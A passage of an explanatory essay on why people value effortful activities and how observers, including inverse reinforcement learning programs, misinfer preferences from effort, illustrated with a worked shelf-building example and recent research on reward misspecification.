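| Well matched to the player | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Much too easy | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Well matched, but luck matters too | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| A lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A game that is much too hard, with a 10 per cent chance of a hit, also scores 0.47. In this simple game, the old advice to match the challenge to the player's skill follows from the formula. When a player almost always hits, each throw resolves little uncertainty. But the formula also implies that a good match isn't enough. The third player hits half the time, like the first, yet should feel much less absorbed because good throws often go unrewarded.

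Melnikoff and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments, four of them preregistered, with several activities. Raising the mutual information increased people's flow, enjoyment and attention to the activity. The usefulness of the rewards didn't explain the results. This fits the formula, which contains only probabilities, so doubling the prize doesn't change the predicted flow.

Effort doesn't appear in the formula either, so a game that takes one tap of a finger could score as high as an exhausting one. If the theory is right, people who enjoy a demanding activity may be enjoying the close connection between what they do and what happens, and just putting up with the exertion. That would fit David and colleagues' view. However, they found no sign that effort felt better in tasks with feedback or a clear end, which should produce flow. Their analysis is a weak test of this, though,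 because they recorded only whether people could use skills they already had, not whether the tasks were at the right level for them, and a trained pilot can still find a simulated mission far too difficult.

### Escaping boredom

People may choose a demanding task because they like it or only because the alternative is dull, so the choice alone doesn't show that they enjoy it. Suppose a minute of mental arithmetic is worth −2 to someone and a minute of staring at a blank screen is worth −5. Given only these options, they will choose the arithmetic every time, although they would rather do neither.

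Raymond Wu, Amanda Ferguson and Michael Inzlicht studied this kind of choice in *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing?* (2023). In 12 studies, people chose repeatedly between a task that took some thought, such as adding numbers, and an option that took none. The effortless option was doing nothing in some studies and watching a computer do the task in others. People often chose to work. This is consistent with the card experiment by Kool and colleagues, because even the easier deck in that experiment gave people something to do. Together, the results suggest that people dislike both effort and idleness, and weigh one against the other.

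Some people strongly dislike idleness. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 2014 that some people left alone with their thoughts gave themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. Wilson's team took this as evidence that people find being left to think unpleasant. This reading surprised Fox, Thompson and colleagues, given earlier research on daydreaming, and they disputed it in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014).

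How bad idleness feels seems to depend on what people have to think about. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes an experiment that gave people pleasant, neutral or unpleasant topics to help them pass the time. Their mood improved with the pleasant topics, worsened with the unpleasant ones and stayed the same with the neutral ones. This makes doing nothing an awkward baseline for measuring how much people like effort. Someone with a lot on their mind may prefer almost any task to doing nothing, while someone looking forward to a holiday may be happy to sit and think about it.

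An easy task can still take effort. *Task Related Effort* raises the possibility that hard and easy tasks require effort in different ways. A guard who has to watch an empty car park all night has a simple job, but may need a lot of effort to stay alert. Doing crosswords is more difficult than watching the car park, but may take the guard less effort. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (2024), Jake Embrey and colleagues studied aversion to effort and aversion to boredom together, and asked how each depends on context. If people avoid both, context should matter, because a moderately hard task can be a relief from something tedious but a burden compared with something entertaining.

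An experimenter can separate the two motives by making the easy option more interesting. Someone who chooses puzzles over a blank wall but not over a good film was probably escaping boredom. If they choose the puzzles over the film too, they must get something more from them, though it could still be the pleasure of solving them rather than the thinking. André's point that busy people are happier than idle ones doesn't separate the motives, since it compares being busy only with having nothing to do.

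### Learning to value effort

Neither flow nor boredom explains why one person takes on difficult tasks of many different kinds while another avoids them all. Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, which he set out in a 1992 review of about 100 studies, attributes part of the difference to what has happened to people in the past. It works like this:

1. Hard work produces a sensation of effort, which at first is unpleasant.
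2. A person or animal repeatedly gets a reward after working hard.
3. The sensation comes to signal that a reward is on its way. It becomes what psychologists call a secondary reinforcer, something that is rewarding because of what it has been paired with, as money is.
4. This makes effort less unpleasant, and perhaps even pleasant.
5. Since different tasks produce a similar sensation, the change carries over to tasks for which nobody has offered a reward.

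Most of Eisenberger's evidence came from hungry animals. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for each reward, while another five had to do it only once. The rats later learned an unrelated task, pressing a lever, and those that had run more for each reward worked harder at it.

With so few rats, the result is only suggestive. David and colleagues also note that Eisenberger reviewed behaviour, not feelings. The rats may have pressed the lever more often because they had learned that persistence is rewarded, without finding the work any less unpleasant.

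Georgia Clay and colleagues tested the theory on people in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), as did Hause Lin and colleagues in *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024).

| | Clay and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people got rewards for | Effort in a memory task | Choosing harder tasks, or doing well |
| What they chose later, without rewards | The difficulty of maths problems | The difficulty of the same task, and of an unrelated one |
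| Result | People rewarded for effort chose harder problems | Limited evidence of an effect on the same task, and mixed evidence on the unrelated one |

In their first experiment, with 121 people, Clay and colleagues based the rewards on how strongly each person's heart responded to the task, which measures effort more directly than the task's difficulty does. Five more experiments tested 1,457 people online. Everyone knew they would no longer earn anything for the maths problems, so they weren't choosing hard ones in the hope of more money.

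A reliable effect can be small. With 1,457 people split evenly into two groups, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to reach the usual threshold for significance. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in any one person. People who had earned rewards for effort may also have guessed that the researchers approved of hard work, and chosen the harder problems to please them.

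Someone who is rewarded for succeeding at something hard might learn to value success rather than effort. Lin and colleagues could separate the two because they rewarded some people for choosing a hard task and others for performing well. They also tested whether the preference extended to an unrelated task. A person who picks the harder version of a familiar task may only be continuing a habit, whereas Eisenberger's theory is that effort itself becomes more attractive. The mixed results on the unrelated task therefore count against that claim, or at least against the idea that a short training session is enough to make effort more attractive.

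School and work provide much longer training. David and colleagues expected effort to feel less unpleasant to people with more education, work experience or relevant training, since these people had probably been rewarded more often for thinking hard. They found no evidence of this, but their test was indirect. They had data on work experience for only 58 of the 358 tasks, and years in a job are a poor measure of which efforts were rewarded. The weaker link between effort and unpleasantness in Asia might reflect long hours of study at school, or it might be that words such as "effort" and "annoyed" have different connotations in different languages.

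People may learn to choose effort without learning to enjoy it. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of pleasure in the faces of 194 people, to avoid relying on what people say. They predicted that rewarding effort would lead to these signs before, during or after a later demanding task. According to the paper's title, cognitive challenges trigger physical signs of pleasure. This is some evidence that thinking hard isn't always unpleasant, though people might smile during a task because they got an answer right. It also doesn't show that the rewards produced the pleasure.

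### Choosing effort for a cause

Charities often raise money through marathons, long bicycle rides and other ordeals, although asking for donations would be easier. In *The Martyrdom Effect* (2013), Christopher Olivola and Eldar Shafir gave one reason this works. They found that people were willing to give more to a cause if they expected to suffer or work hard in the process than if they expected to enjoy themselves. Unlike effort justification, this effect occurs before people have made any effort, so they have no past suffering to justify.

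One of their five experiments used real money and actual pain, so the effect isn't limited to what people imagine they would do. Another tested whether people take the unpleasantness of a fundraising event as a sign that the charity is worthwhile, but this didn't explain the effect. People expected a painful contribution to be more meaningful, which accounted for part of the effect. The effect was strongest for causes connected with human suffering. Enjoyment of running can't by itself explain why someone would pay more to run for famine relief than to run for a new park.

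People who are willing to run for a charity may still prefer a picnic that helps just as much. When the charity offers only a run, helping requires effort. If it also offers a picnic that raises the same amount, the extra effort of running does no additional good, and Hull's law of least work predicts that people will choose the picnic. If people want to make a sacrifice only when the cause requires one, the run should lose its appeal. People who still choose it must be getting something else out of it, such as admiration, exercise or the satisfaction of having suffered. When the run is the only option, a donor's willingness to do it doesn't show which of these motives they have.

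Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2020) found that young children went to needless trouble to get something when they were playing, but acted efficiently on the same kind of task when they had a practical purpose. The children therefore knew the easier way and could use it. Chu and Schulz suggest that children at play set themselves problems with arbitrary goals and unnecessary costs, and that this may help them learn in the long run. The prize is there mainly to give the game a point, so a child who takes a long route to fetch a pencil may not value the pencil itself.

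### Differences between people

Adults also vary in how much they like mental work. The need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." In an early experiment, people read a text that contained several arguments and then took a memory test they hadn't expected. Those with a higher need for cognition remembered more of the arguments, which suggests that they had thought harder about the text without being told to.

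This shows that they put in more effort, but not that they enjoyed it. A 1996 review by John Cacioppo and colleagues covered over 100 studies of the need for cognition. In some of the studies that asked people how much they had enjoyed a mental task, those with a higher need for cognition had enjoyed it more, while others found no relation. David and colleagues suggest that even people with a high need for cognition may find the effort unpleasant. They may care more about feeling competent, or be better at difficult tasks and so succeed more often. Some of the statements on the questionnaire are about enjoying new solutions to problems, which are a product of thinking rather than the effort itself.

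One way to test whether people enjoy thinking itself or mainly enjoy solving things would be to give them hard puzzles that they fail to solve. If they enjoy the thinking, they should still have a good time, since satisfaction doesn't depend on the result in the formula for the value of effort itself. If they mainly enjoy solving things, most of their pleasure should disappear. The experimenters would have to keep people from discovering that they would fail, or some would give up early.

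People also differ in how a product's value changes as it takes more effort to get. In the stair-climbing study by Marcowski and colleagues, 91 people chose between money and a mug worth 15 złoty (about 4 dollars) that came with a climb of 45 to 270 steps. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each person's choices in each condition and sorted the curves by shape. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

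| What happened to the mug's value as the climb got longer | Climb still to come | Climb already done |
|---|---|---|
| It fell throughout | 41% | 25% |
| It rose throughout | 8% | 16% |
| It changed direction | 51% | 59% |

A curve that rises and then falls needs a benefit that dominates at first and a cost that catches up later. Marcowski and colleagues give an example in which the value of an item is

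V × (1 + 2 × E^1.5 − 1.5 × E^3)

where E is the effort as a share of the longest climb. For a mug worth 15 złoty with no climb, the value rises to 25 at about 206 steps and then falls to 22.5 at 270. A person with this curve would prefer a mug that took 200 steps to one that took 100, and also to one that took all 270. An observer who saw only the first choice would think they liked climbing, and one who saw only the second would think they disliked it.

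The percentages are less certain than the general point. People considered only five lengths of climb, and the full model is so flexible that a few inconsistent choices could bend someone's curve. Marcowski and colleagues treat the shapes as examples of how people vary rather than as separate types of person. Their model predicted about 72 per cent of choices correctly, compared with about 67 per cent for the next best model, but it made the best predictions in only about a third of individual cases.

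People also hadn't climbed the number of steps they were choosing about. In the more realistic version, everyone did 270 steps on an exercise machine beforehand, and some were then told they had earned the mug with a climb of 45 or 115 steps. In the other version, both the climb and the mug were imaginary. The two columns of the table also describe different people, so they don't show that any one person's curve went from falling to rising. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask the same person to price the mug before and after real climbs of different lengths.

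## What goes wrong when preference is inferred from effort

An observer who sees someone climb 200 steps for a mug can't tell how much the person wanted the mug without assuming something about the climb. Observers usually assume that people choose the option with the highest reward after subtracting its cost, apart from occasional mistakes, and work backwards from the choice to the reward that would explain it. Psychologists think people do this when they watch one another, and computer scientists have written programs that do it too.

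### People and programs as observers

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from a young age, people implicitly assume that others choose goals and actions to get the most reward relative to the cost. This assumption lets them infer from someone's behaviour what that person wants and knows, how competent they are and whether they are friendly. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, add that the theory allows for differences between people. A heavier box is harder for anyone to carry, for example, but how much harder depends on their strength. An observer who accounts for such differences could in principle also account for someone who likes carrying boxes.

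*AGENT* (2021) tests machines on some of these ideas, using videos modelled on experiments with infants. In some videos, a character moves around something hidden behind a screen. The screen then falls to reveal either an obstacle that explains the detour or one that the character could have passed with less effort. A viewer who expects people not to waste effort should find the second ending surprising. Other videos test whether the viewer can weigh the reward of a goal against the cost of reaching it. The benchmark divides utility into positive rewards and negative costs, so a program could do well on it without accounting for the possibility that someone might enjoy the longer route.

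The best-known method for machines to infer preferences is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to earn as much reward as possible from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists their two motivations as modelling how people and animals learn and giving a program a reward function it could use to behave successfully itself.

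A wrong reward function does more harm in some uses than in others. If it misrepresents why a carpenter works, a robot can still use it to copy her movements, but a program can't rely on it to spend her money for her.

### The noisy choice rule

People don't always take the option that is best for them, so most observers of this kind allow for some noise. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a common rule for this. In simplified notation, it is

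P(option) = exp(b × net value of the option) / sum, over all options, of exp(b × net value)

where b is the rationality parameter. When b is zero, the person is equally likely to take any option. As b grows, they become almost certain to take the best one. If someone is deciding whether to do a job or stay at home, and staying at home is worth nothing, the rule becomes

P(job) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × net value of the job))

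When b is 1, a person accepts a job with a net value of 2 about 88 per cent of the time and a job with a net value of −2 about 12 per cent of the time. When b is 0.5, those figures are about 73 and 27 per cent.

To infer the reward from a choice, the observer starts with a probability for each possible reward, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose b is 1 and the observer thinks a shelf is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10 to someone, who then accepts a job with an effort cost of 8 to get it. The chance of accepting was 88 per cent if the shelf is worth 10 and only 1.8 per cent if it is worth 4, so the observer is now 98 per cent sure that it is worth 10.

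### A shelf that seems worth too much

This conclusion follows only if the job really costs the person 8 on balance. Suppose the shelf's prior value is in fact 4, in units of 20 dollars, or 80 dollars as in the first section. On different days, someone offers the builder kits for the same shelf that take different amounts of effort, e. The effort costs 2e in toil but gives back e in satisfaction, and it also raises the value of the shelf with w at 0.05. Putting both of the formulas from the first section together, the net value of accepting a kit is

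4 × (1 + 0.05e) + e − 2e = 4 − 0.8e

This is positive when e is below 5, so the builder tends to accept kits that take less effort than that and refuse the rest.

The observer knows the toil costs 2e, perhaps from what people charge for dull work, but thinks effort has no other effect. It sees that the builder accepts about half of the kits with e at 5, so the builder must be indifferent between building one and staying at home. Since the toil costs 10, the observer infers that the shelf is worth 10, or 200 dollars. The 10 actually consists of 4 in prior value, 1 that the effort adds to the shelf, and 5 in satisfaction from the work.

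The mistake doesn't make the observer's predictions worse. The observer's estimate of the net value, 10 − 2e, is exactly 2.5 times the true one. The choice rule depends only on b multiplied by the net value, so the two errors cancel if the observer's estimate of b is the true b divided by 2.5. The table assumes this, with a true b of 1 for the builder and an estimate of 0.4.

| Effort the kit takes | True net value | Observer's estimate | Chance of accepting, by either calculation |
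|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −0.8 | −2 | 31% |
| 8 | −2.4 | −6 | 8% |

The observer greatly overestimates how much the builder wants the shelf, and also overestimates how erratically they choose. Observing another million decisions about kits would only make it more confident in both errors. It is not unusual to estimate the noise in choices along with the preferences, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does. If the observer had also seen the builder choose between sums of money, the builder would seem much more careless about shelves. That might cast doubt on the estimates, although people could well be more careless about carpentry than about money.

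The example assumes that the builder foresees how much the work will add to the shelf's value. Otherwise, the builder would stop accepting kits at an effort of 4, and the observer would infer a value of 8, which is still double the true value. The example also assumes that effort remains a cost on balance. If effort gave back 3e, the builder would prefer kits that take more work, and the observer would notice that its model couldn't explain this.

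### Why behaviour fits so many motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is much more general. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

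At least four descriptions fit the builder's choices equally well:

- The shelf is worth 4 to them, they get some satisfaction from the work, and b is 1.
- The shelf is worth 10 to them, they only dislike the work, and b is 0.4.
- They want nothing at all, and accept kits in these proportions out of habit.
- They want the opposite of what they seem to want, and tend to choose what they like least. (If both b and the net values change sign, the choice rule gives the same probabilities.)

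Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so collecting more data can't help. They also show that whatever a program does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function consistent with all the observed behavior under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the habit or the perverse chooser, though both seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for simplicity measured as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The habit is about as simple as an explanation can be, since it describes only the behaviour. Reversing both what someone wants and how they choose, which produces the perverse chooser, adds very little to the length. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic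 description to be long because it has to include the size of each bias in each situation, but their argument for this is informal. In the shelf example, too, choosing the simpler account gives the wrong answer, because the true account needs two more numbers than the observer's.

People still manage to understand one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs can't come from observation alone. "Effort is only a cost" is one such assumption. It helps the observer rule out the habit and the perverse chooser, but it also leads the observer to choose the wrong one of the two remaining descriptions.

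A similar problem arises with mental effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who can make better choices by paying attention, which has a cost. An analyst who knows either how much people value each outcome or what attention costs them can work out the other. An analyst who knows neither can make almost any combination fit. The data would even be consistent with someone who values every outcome equally and for whom attention has no cost. The paper excludes this case by requiring attention to have some minimum cost, but many other combinations still fit.

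*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that an observer can identify the reward function exactly if it knows one way of behaving that earns an average reward of zero in every situation. In the shelf example, staying at home does this. If the observer also knew that b was 1, it could recover 4 − 0.8e from the builder's choices. It would then know that the shelf was worth 4 and that effort had a net cost of only 0.8 per unit for this builder. But it wouldn't know whether that was because they enjoyed the work or because they were strong and found it easy.

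### Three ways to help badly

Suppose an observer infers from a builder's effort how much the builder wants a shelf, and a helper, such as a program or a friend, relies on that inference and has a finished shelf delivered. The helper may overestimate how much the shelf matters to the builder, mistake the pleasure of building it for the value of having it, or assume the builder valued it from the start when that value arose later.

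An observer can overstate how much the goal matters. Here the observer believes the shelf is worth 200 dollars, so the helper spends 120 dollars of the builder's money on a finished one. Without the work, the shelf is worth only 80 dollars to the builder, who therefore loses 40 dollars. This mistake can happen even if the builder doesn't enjoy the work. A strong, experienced builder who gets nothing from the work except the shelf, but for whom the work costs only 0.8 per unit, would make the same choices and suffer the same loss.

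The observer may also be wrong about which options the person knew they had. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Similarly, someone may spend a weekend building a shelf only because they don't know that the shop round the corner sells them.

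Sunk costs can make the exaggeration worse. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) analyses an imaginary person who gives too much weight to immediate costs, honours sunk costs, and doesn't realise that they do either. With only the first bias, the person might give up halfway, but their total cost could never exceed the value of the goal. With both, the goal seems more valuable each time they incur another cost, and their total cost has no limit. An observer who treats the total effort as a minimum for the goal's value could overestimate it by any factor. The sunk-cost bias can also help such a person, by keeping them going when they would otherwise have abandoned something worth finishing.

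**Crediting the goal with the pleasure of the activity.** Imagine another builder, who also values the shelf at 4 and whose effort costs 2e, but who enjoys only the start of each project. The first two units of effort give back 3 each, and the rest give back nothing. To keep things simple, the work adds nothing to the shelf's value. For any kit that takes at least two units of effort, the net value is

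4 + 6 − 2e = 10 − 2e

This is what the observer assumes. Its predictions for all of these kits are right, and this time its estimate of b can be right too. But it thinks a delivered shelf would be worth 10, when 6 of that is the pleasure of building. If the builder would otherwise have accepted a kit that takes two units of effort, the project would have been worth 6 to them. The helper expects delivery to raise this to 10, but it falls to 4 even if delivery is free.

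*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism, that inverse reinforcement learning treats the total value of an outcome as a basic reward. People often value one thing because they believe it will lead to another, as when someone wants a shelf only to get their books off the floor. The paper concludes that a program needs to represent why people value an outcome as well as how much. When effort is enjoyable, the dependence can be reversed, and someone may want the shelf mainly as a reason to do some carpentry. The children in Chu and Schulz's study, who took needless trouble to reach a pencil in a game, would gain little if an adult handed it to them.

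An observer can mistake value that effort created for a preference the person already had. In the first section, the builder's shelf was worth 80 dollars to them on Friday and 160 dollars on Monday, when they turned down 150. A helper who sees the refusal might conclude that the builder has always loved such shelves, and buy them a ready-made one for 120 dollars. But the builder has put no work into the new shelf, so it is worth only 80 dollars to them. The helper is right about what the finished shelf is worth on Monday, but wrong to apply that figure to a shelf the builder didn't build. It would be the same mistake to use the bids of Norton and colleagues' box builders to estimate what a ready-made box was worth to students.

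Most methods leave no room for values to change in this way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of imperfect people assume they behave the same way over time. The paper instead considers someone who is still learning, which is more realistic, but discovering what one likes is different from coming to like it. Later choices are the better guide if people are learning about preferences that don't change, but if work creates value, those choices are a good guide only to what people want now and are misleading about what they wanted before. People may make this mistake about themselves too, if Bem is right that they infer their own attitudes from their behaviour.

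### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

No observer has a perfect model of how people behave, so a useful method has to tolerate some misspecification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how much. In their framework, the person has a true reward function, and some process turns it into behaviour. The observer assumes a different process and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under that assumption. The misspecification is harmless if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one.

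Two reward functions are equivalent under a strict standard if they rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, and under a lenient standard if they only agree on which ways of behaving are best.

| What the observer assumes | Harmless under the strict standard | Harmless under the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best option | Nothing | Nothing |
| The person follows the noisy choice rule | A wrong value of b, and nothing else | Any process in which the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |

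A wrong value of b is harmless for the same reason that the observer predicted so well in the shelf example. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by a positive number has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying b by the same number. Multiplying the rewards this way never changes which of two options is better, so the observer can be wrong about b and still get the ranking right.

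Whether the observer in the shelf example meets these standards depends on what it is meant to infer. If the true reward includes everything the builder gets from a kit, such as satisfaction, it is 4 − 0.8e. The observer's estimate of 10 − 2e is a multiple of this, so it ranks all the kits and staying at home correctly, which meets the strict standard. But if the observer is meant to infer the shelf's prior value minus the toil, the true figure is 4 − 2e, and 10 − 2e isn't a multiple of that. For a kit with e = 3, the true figure is −2, so the shelf alone wouldn't justify the toil. The observer estimates 4, so it gets the best choice wrong and fails even the lenient standard.

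So an observer can use the same inference to predict which kits the builder will accept, but not to determine what the shelf is worth. The observer's ranking is correct until it includes cash, because the observer overvalues the shelf but not the cash. The builder would rather have 120 dollars than a delivered shelf, but the observer expects the opposite.

Delivering a shelf also changes how the world works, since until now a shelf appeared only after someone had built it. Skalse and Abate show that the usual models can't guarantee the right answer after such a change. In their framework, the reward can depend on the situation, the action and what happens next. An event that never happened while the observer was watching, such as a shelf arriving without any work, could therefore have any reward without affecting the person's behaviour.

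In the shelf example, the observer estimates the value of a finished shelf by extrapolating from kits that take a little work. This would be reasonable if value always changed gradually with effort, but Inzlicht and colleagues suspect that some effects occur as a single jump from no effort to some effort. If so, even a kit with only one screw to tighten could be a poor basis for estimating the value of a finished shelf.

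In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour in the same way. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much people discount future rewards, or about what their actions lead to, the usual models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large. Discounting matters for effort because the work usually comes before the reward. Someone building a shelf, for example, has to want it more if they are impatient than if they are patient to take on the same work and wait. Skalse and Abate advise caution in using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want.

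These results are about the worst case, so they show that small misspecifications can cause large errors, not that they usually do. Skalse and Abate also proved that a small change in behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, but they acknowledge in their longer paper that the proof shows this only for reward functions very close to zero. A person with such a reward function would hardly care what happened. In the same paper, they cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, who confirmed that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors but found that more accurate models reduce them.

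Freedman and colleagues' simulations give some idea of what happens in less extreme cases. A simulated person showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot was often wrong about which other routes the person could have taken. For every type of mistake the researchers tested, the typical loss was zero because the robot usually arrived at an equally good plan. The average loss was sometimes much higher because a few cases went very badly. In a further simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they took a long one through lava. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it badly misjudged what they wanted.

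### When enjoyment hides a strong preference

An observer who learns that the builder likes carpentry may overcorrect. If it decides that effort costs this person hardly anything, it will infer that they hardly care about the shelf. The original kit choices fit this conclusion as well as the exaggerated one. Whatever cost per unit of effort the observer assumes, it will infer a value of five times that cost and adjust b to match.

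| Assumed cost per unit of effort, on balance | Inferred value of the shelf | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 |

The table also shows that the observer doesn't have to understand why effort has a low cost for someone. To infer the right value in this example, it only needs to know the net cost, which is the cost of the effort minus any value the person gets from the effort itself.

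When people enjoy the work more than they dislike it, their effort says almost nothing about the goal. Suppose a carpenter spends ten hours building a wheelchair ramp for her father. As in the first section, each hour gives her 7 dollars' worth of satisfaction and involves toil that she would pay 5 dollars to avoid. If R stands for the total satisfaction, the rule for when to start becomes

p × V ≥ C − R

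Here C is 50 and R is 70, so even if she is certain to succeed, she would build the ramp as long as it was worth more than −20 dollars to her. She would build it whether it was useless or worth 5,000 dollars to her.

Suppose a carpenter who enjoys her work wants to build a ramp for her father. Her effort shows only the minimum value she places on the ramp, and an observer who treats that minimum as an estimate will conclude that she doesn't care about it. When timber is scarce, a helper might then give it to someone who complains about every hour of work, reasoning that only a person who really wanted the result would put up with the work. The carpenter's father would go without a ramp, though she might have built it even if she hated carpentry.

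The observer can't avoid these errors by using the average cost of effort, because people differ too widely. In Marcowski and colleagues' study, a longer climb ahead lowered the mug's value for some participants and raised it for others. An observer who assumed the same cost for everyone would overestimate how much some participants wanted the mug and underestimate it for others.

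## Telling prior value from added value

The observer in the shelf example could not learn whether the shelf was worth 4 or 10 to the builder just by watching them accept and refuse kits, however long it watched. It would do better to ask a question or change the offer.

### A price before the work

On Friday, the observer could ask how much the builder would pay to have a finished shelf delivered. Each unit of value is 20 dollars, so the builder should name about 80 dollars if the shelf is worth 4 units to them and about 200 if it is worth 10. The observer could ask again on Monday to measure how much the value has risen, and so detect effort justification and the IKEA effect. Drawing the price at random, as Norton and colleagues did, gives the builder a reason to answer honestly both times.

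The question has to be about a delivered shelf because a price for the kit would include whatever the builder expects to get out of the work, just as donors in studies of the martyrdom effect gave more because they expected to suffer. Even the price of a delivered shelf can rise without the effort having added value, if the builder has never owned one and learns only on Monday how useful it is. The price can also stay the same when effort did add value, since someone who said 80 dollars on Friday may repeat it on Monday to seem consistent. Comparing the two prices also misses the sunk-cost effect whenever people persist without liking the goal any better.

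### The same shelf without the work

If effort were only a cost, the builder would always choose a finished shelf over a kit for the same shelf at the same price. Someone who prefers the kit probably expects to get something from the work. This choice can therefore reveal enjoyment of challenge and any other added value that people look forward to.

However, it separates 4 from 10 only if delivery has a price. Suppose the builder can have either a free kit that takes two units of effort or a free finished shelf. The kit is worth 2.4 to the builder and the finished shelf 4, while the observer thinks they are worth 6 and 10. With either set of values, the builder should take the finished shelf. But the true gap is 1.6, or 32 dollars, and the observer's estimate of it is 4, or 80 dollars. If delivery costs 50 dollars, the observer expects the builder to pay for it, but the builder will usually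 make the shelf from the kit instead.

The other builder, who enjoys only the start of each project, is easier to identify. The same kit is worth 6 to them and the finished shelf is worth 4, so they will usually refuse the finished shelf even when it is free.

A builder may also refuse a free shelf because they suspect it is badly made or don't want to owe anyone a favour. The observer has to make the offer before the work starts, because a builder who has finished may refuse to swap their shelf for an identical one out of attachment to it, whether or not they enjoyed making it.

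### Assigning the work and varying its amount

An experimenter can decide at random who works. Norton and colleagues did this with a storage box, so they could attribute the extra 30 cents that builders bid for it to the building. Random assignment can detect effort justification, the IKEA effect or the sunk-cost effect, depending on what the experimenter measures afterwards. It doesn't show which part of the work mattered, because people who build a box also handle it for longer and learn how it fits together. It also gives an average, which is weak evidence about any one builder. And people may get less satisfaction from work that someone else assigned them.

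Another approach is to keep the reward the same and vary the work it takes. Varying the work still to come shows the net cost of effort, and varying the work already done shows how much value past effort adds, as with the pigeons that had pecked once or 20 times for the same food. In the shelf example, the observer could expose the mistake by offering cash along with the kits. The builder would want about 16 dollars for each extra unit of effort, but an observer who thinks the shelf is worth 10 would expect them to want 40.

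But the 16 dollars is a net figure, so it doesn't show how much the builder enjoys carpentry. People may also assume that a reward is better if it takes more work to get. If value jumps as soon as there is any effort, comparing small amounts of effort with large ones will miss the jump.

### Prices from people who did no work

Makers might value an object more because it is better than the alternatives. To check this, an experimenter can ask people who didn't make the object to price it. Outsiders bid 5 cents for origami that its makers valued at 23 cents, so quality alone doesn't explain the makers' valuation. The gap suggests that makers get something from the object that outsiders don't, such as pride or a feeling of ownership.

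An outsider's price for a shelf can differ from the price its builder would have given before building it. If people chose whether to build, the builders may have liked shelves more than the outsiders all along. Outsiders may also overlook real advantages, such as a shelf that exactly fits an alcove in the builder's house. If they know how long the work took, they may bid more because of the effort heuristic, which would make the value added by building look smaller than it is.

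### When choices only seem to change preferences

Research on choice shows that comparing a person's valuations before and after an event can mislead, even though both come from the same person. In a procedure that Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank or rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rank or rate the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Researchers call the sum of these two changes the "spread". For some 50 years, they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like, and they usually attributed the change to dissonance caused by the choice.

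Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and their choice is a second measure. Suppose 100 people all rank print A seventh and print B ninth. Of these, 75 do prefer A, but the other 25 have always liked B slightly more and ranked the two carelessly. The figures below are invented.

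| Print the person has always preferred, and chooses | People | First ranking | Second ranking | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | A two places above B | A three places above B | 1 |
| B | 25 | A two places above B | B one place above A | 3 |

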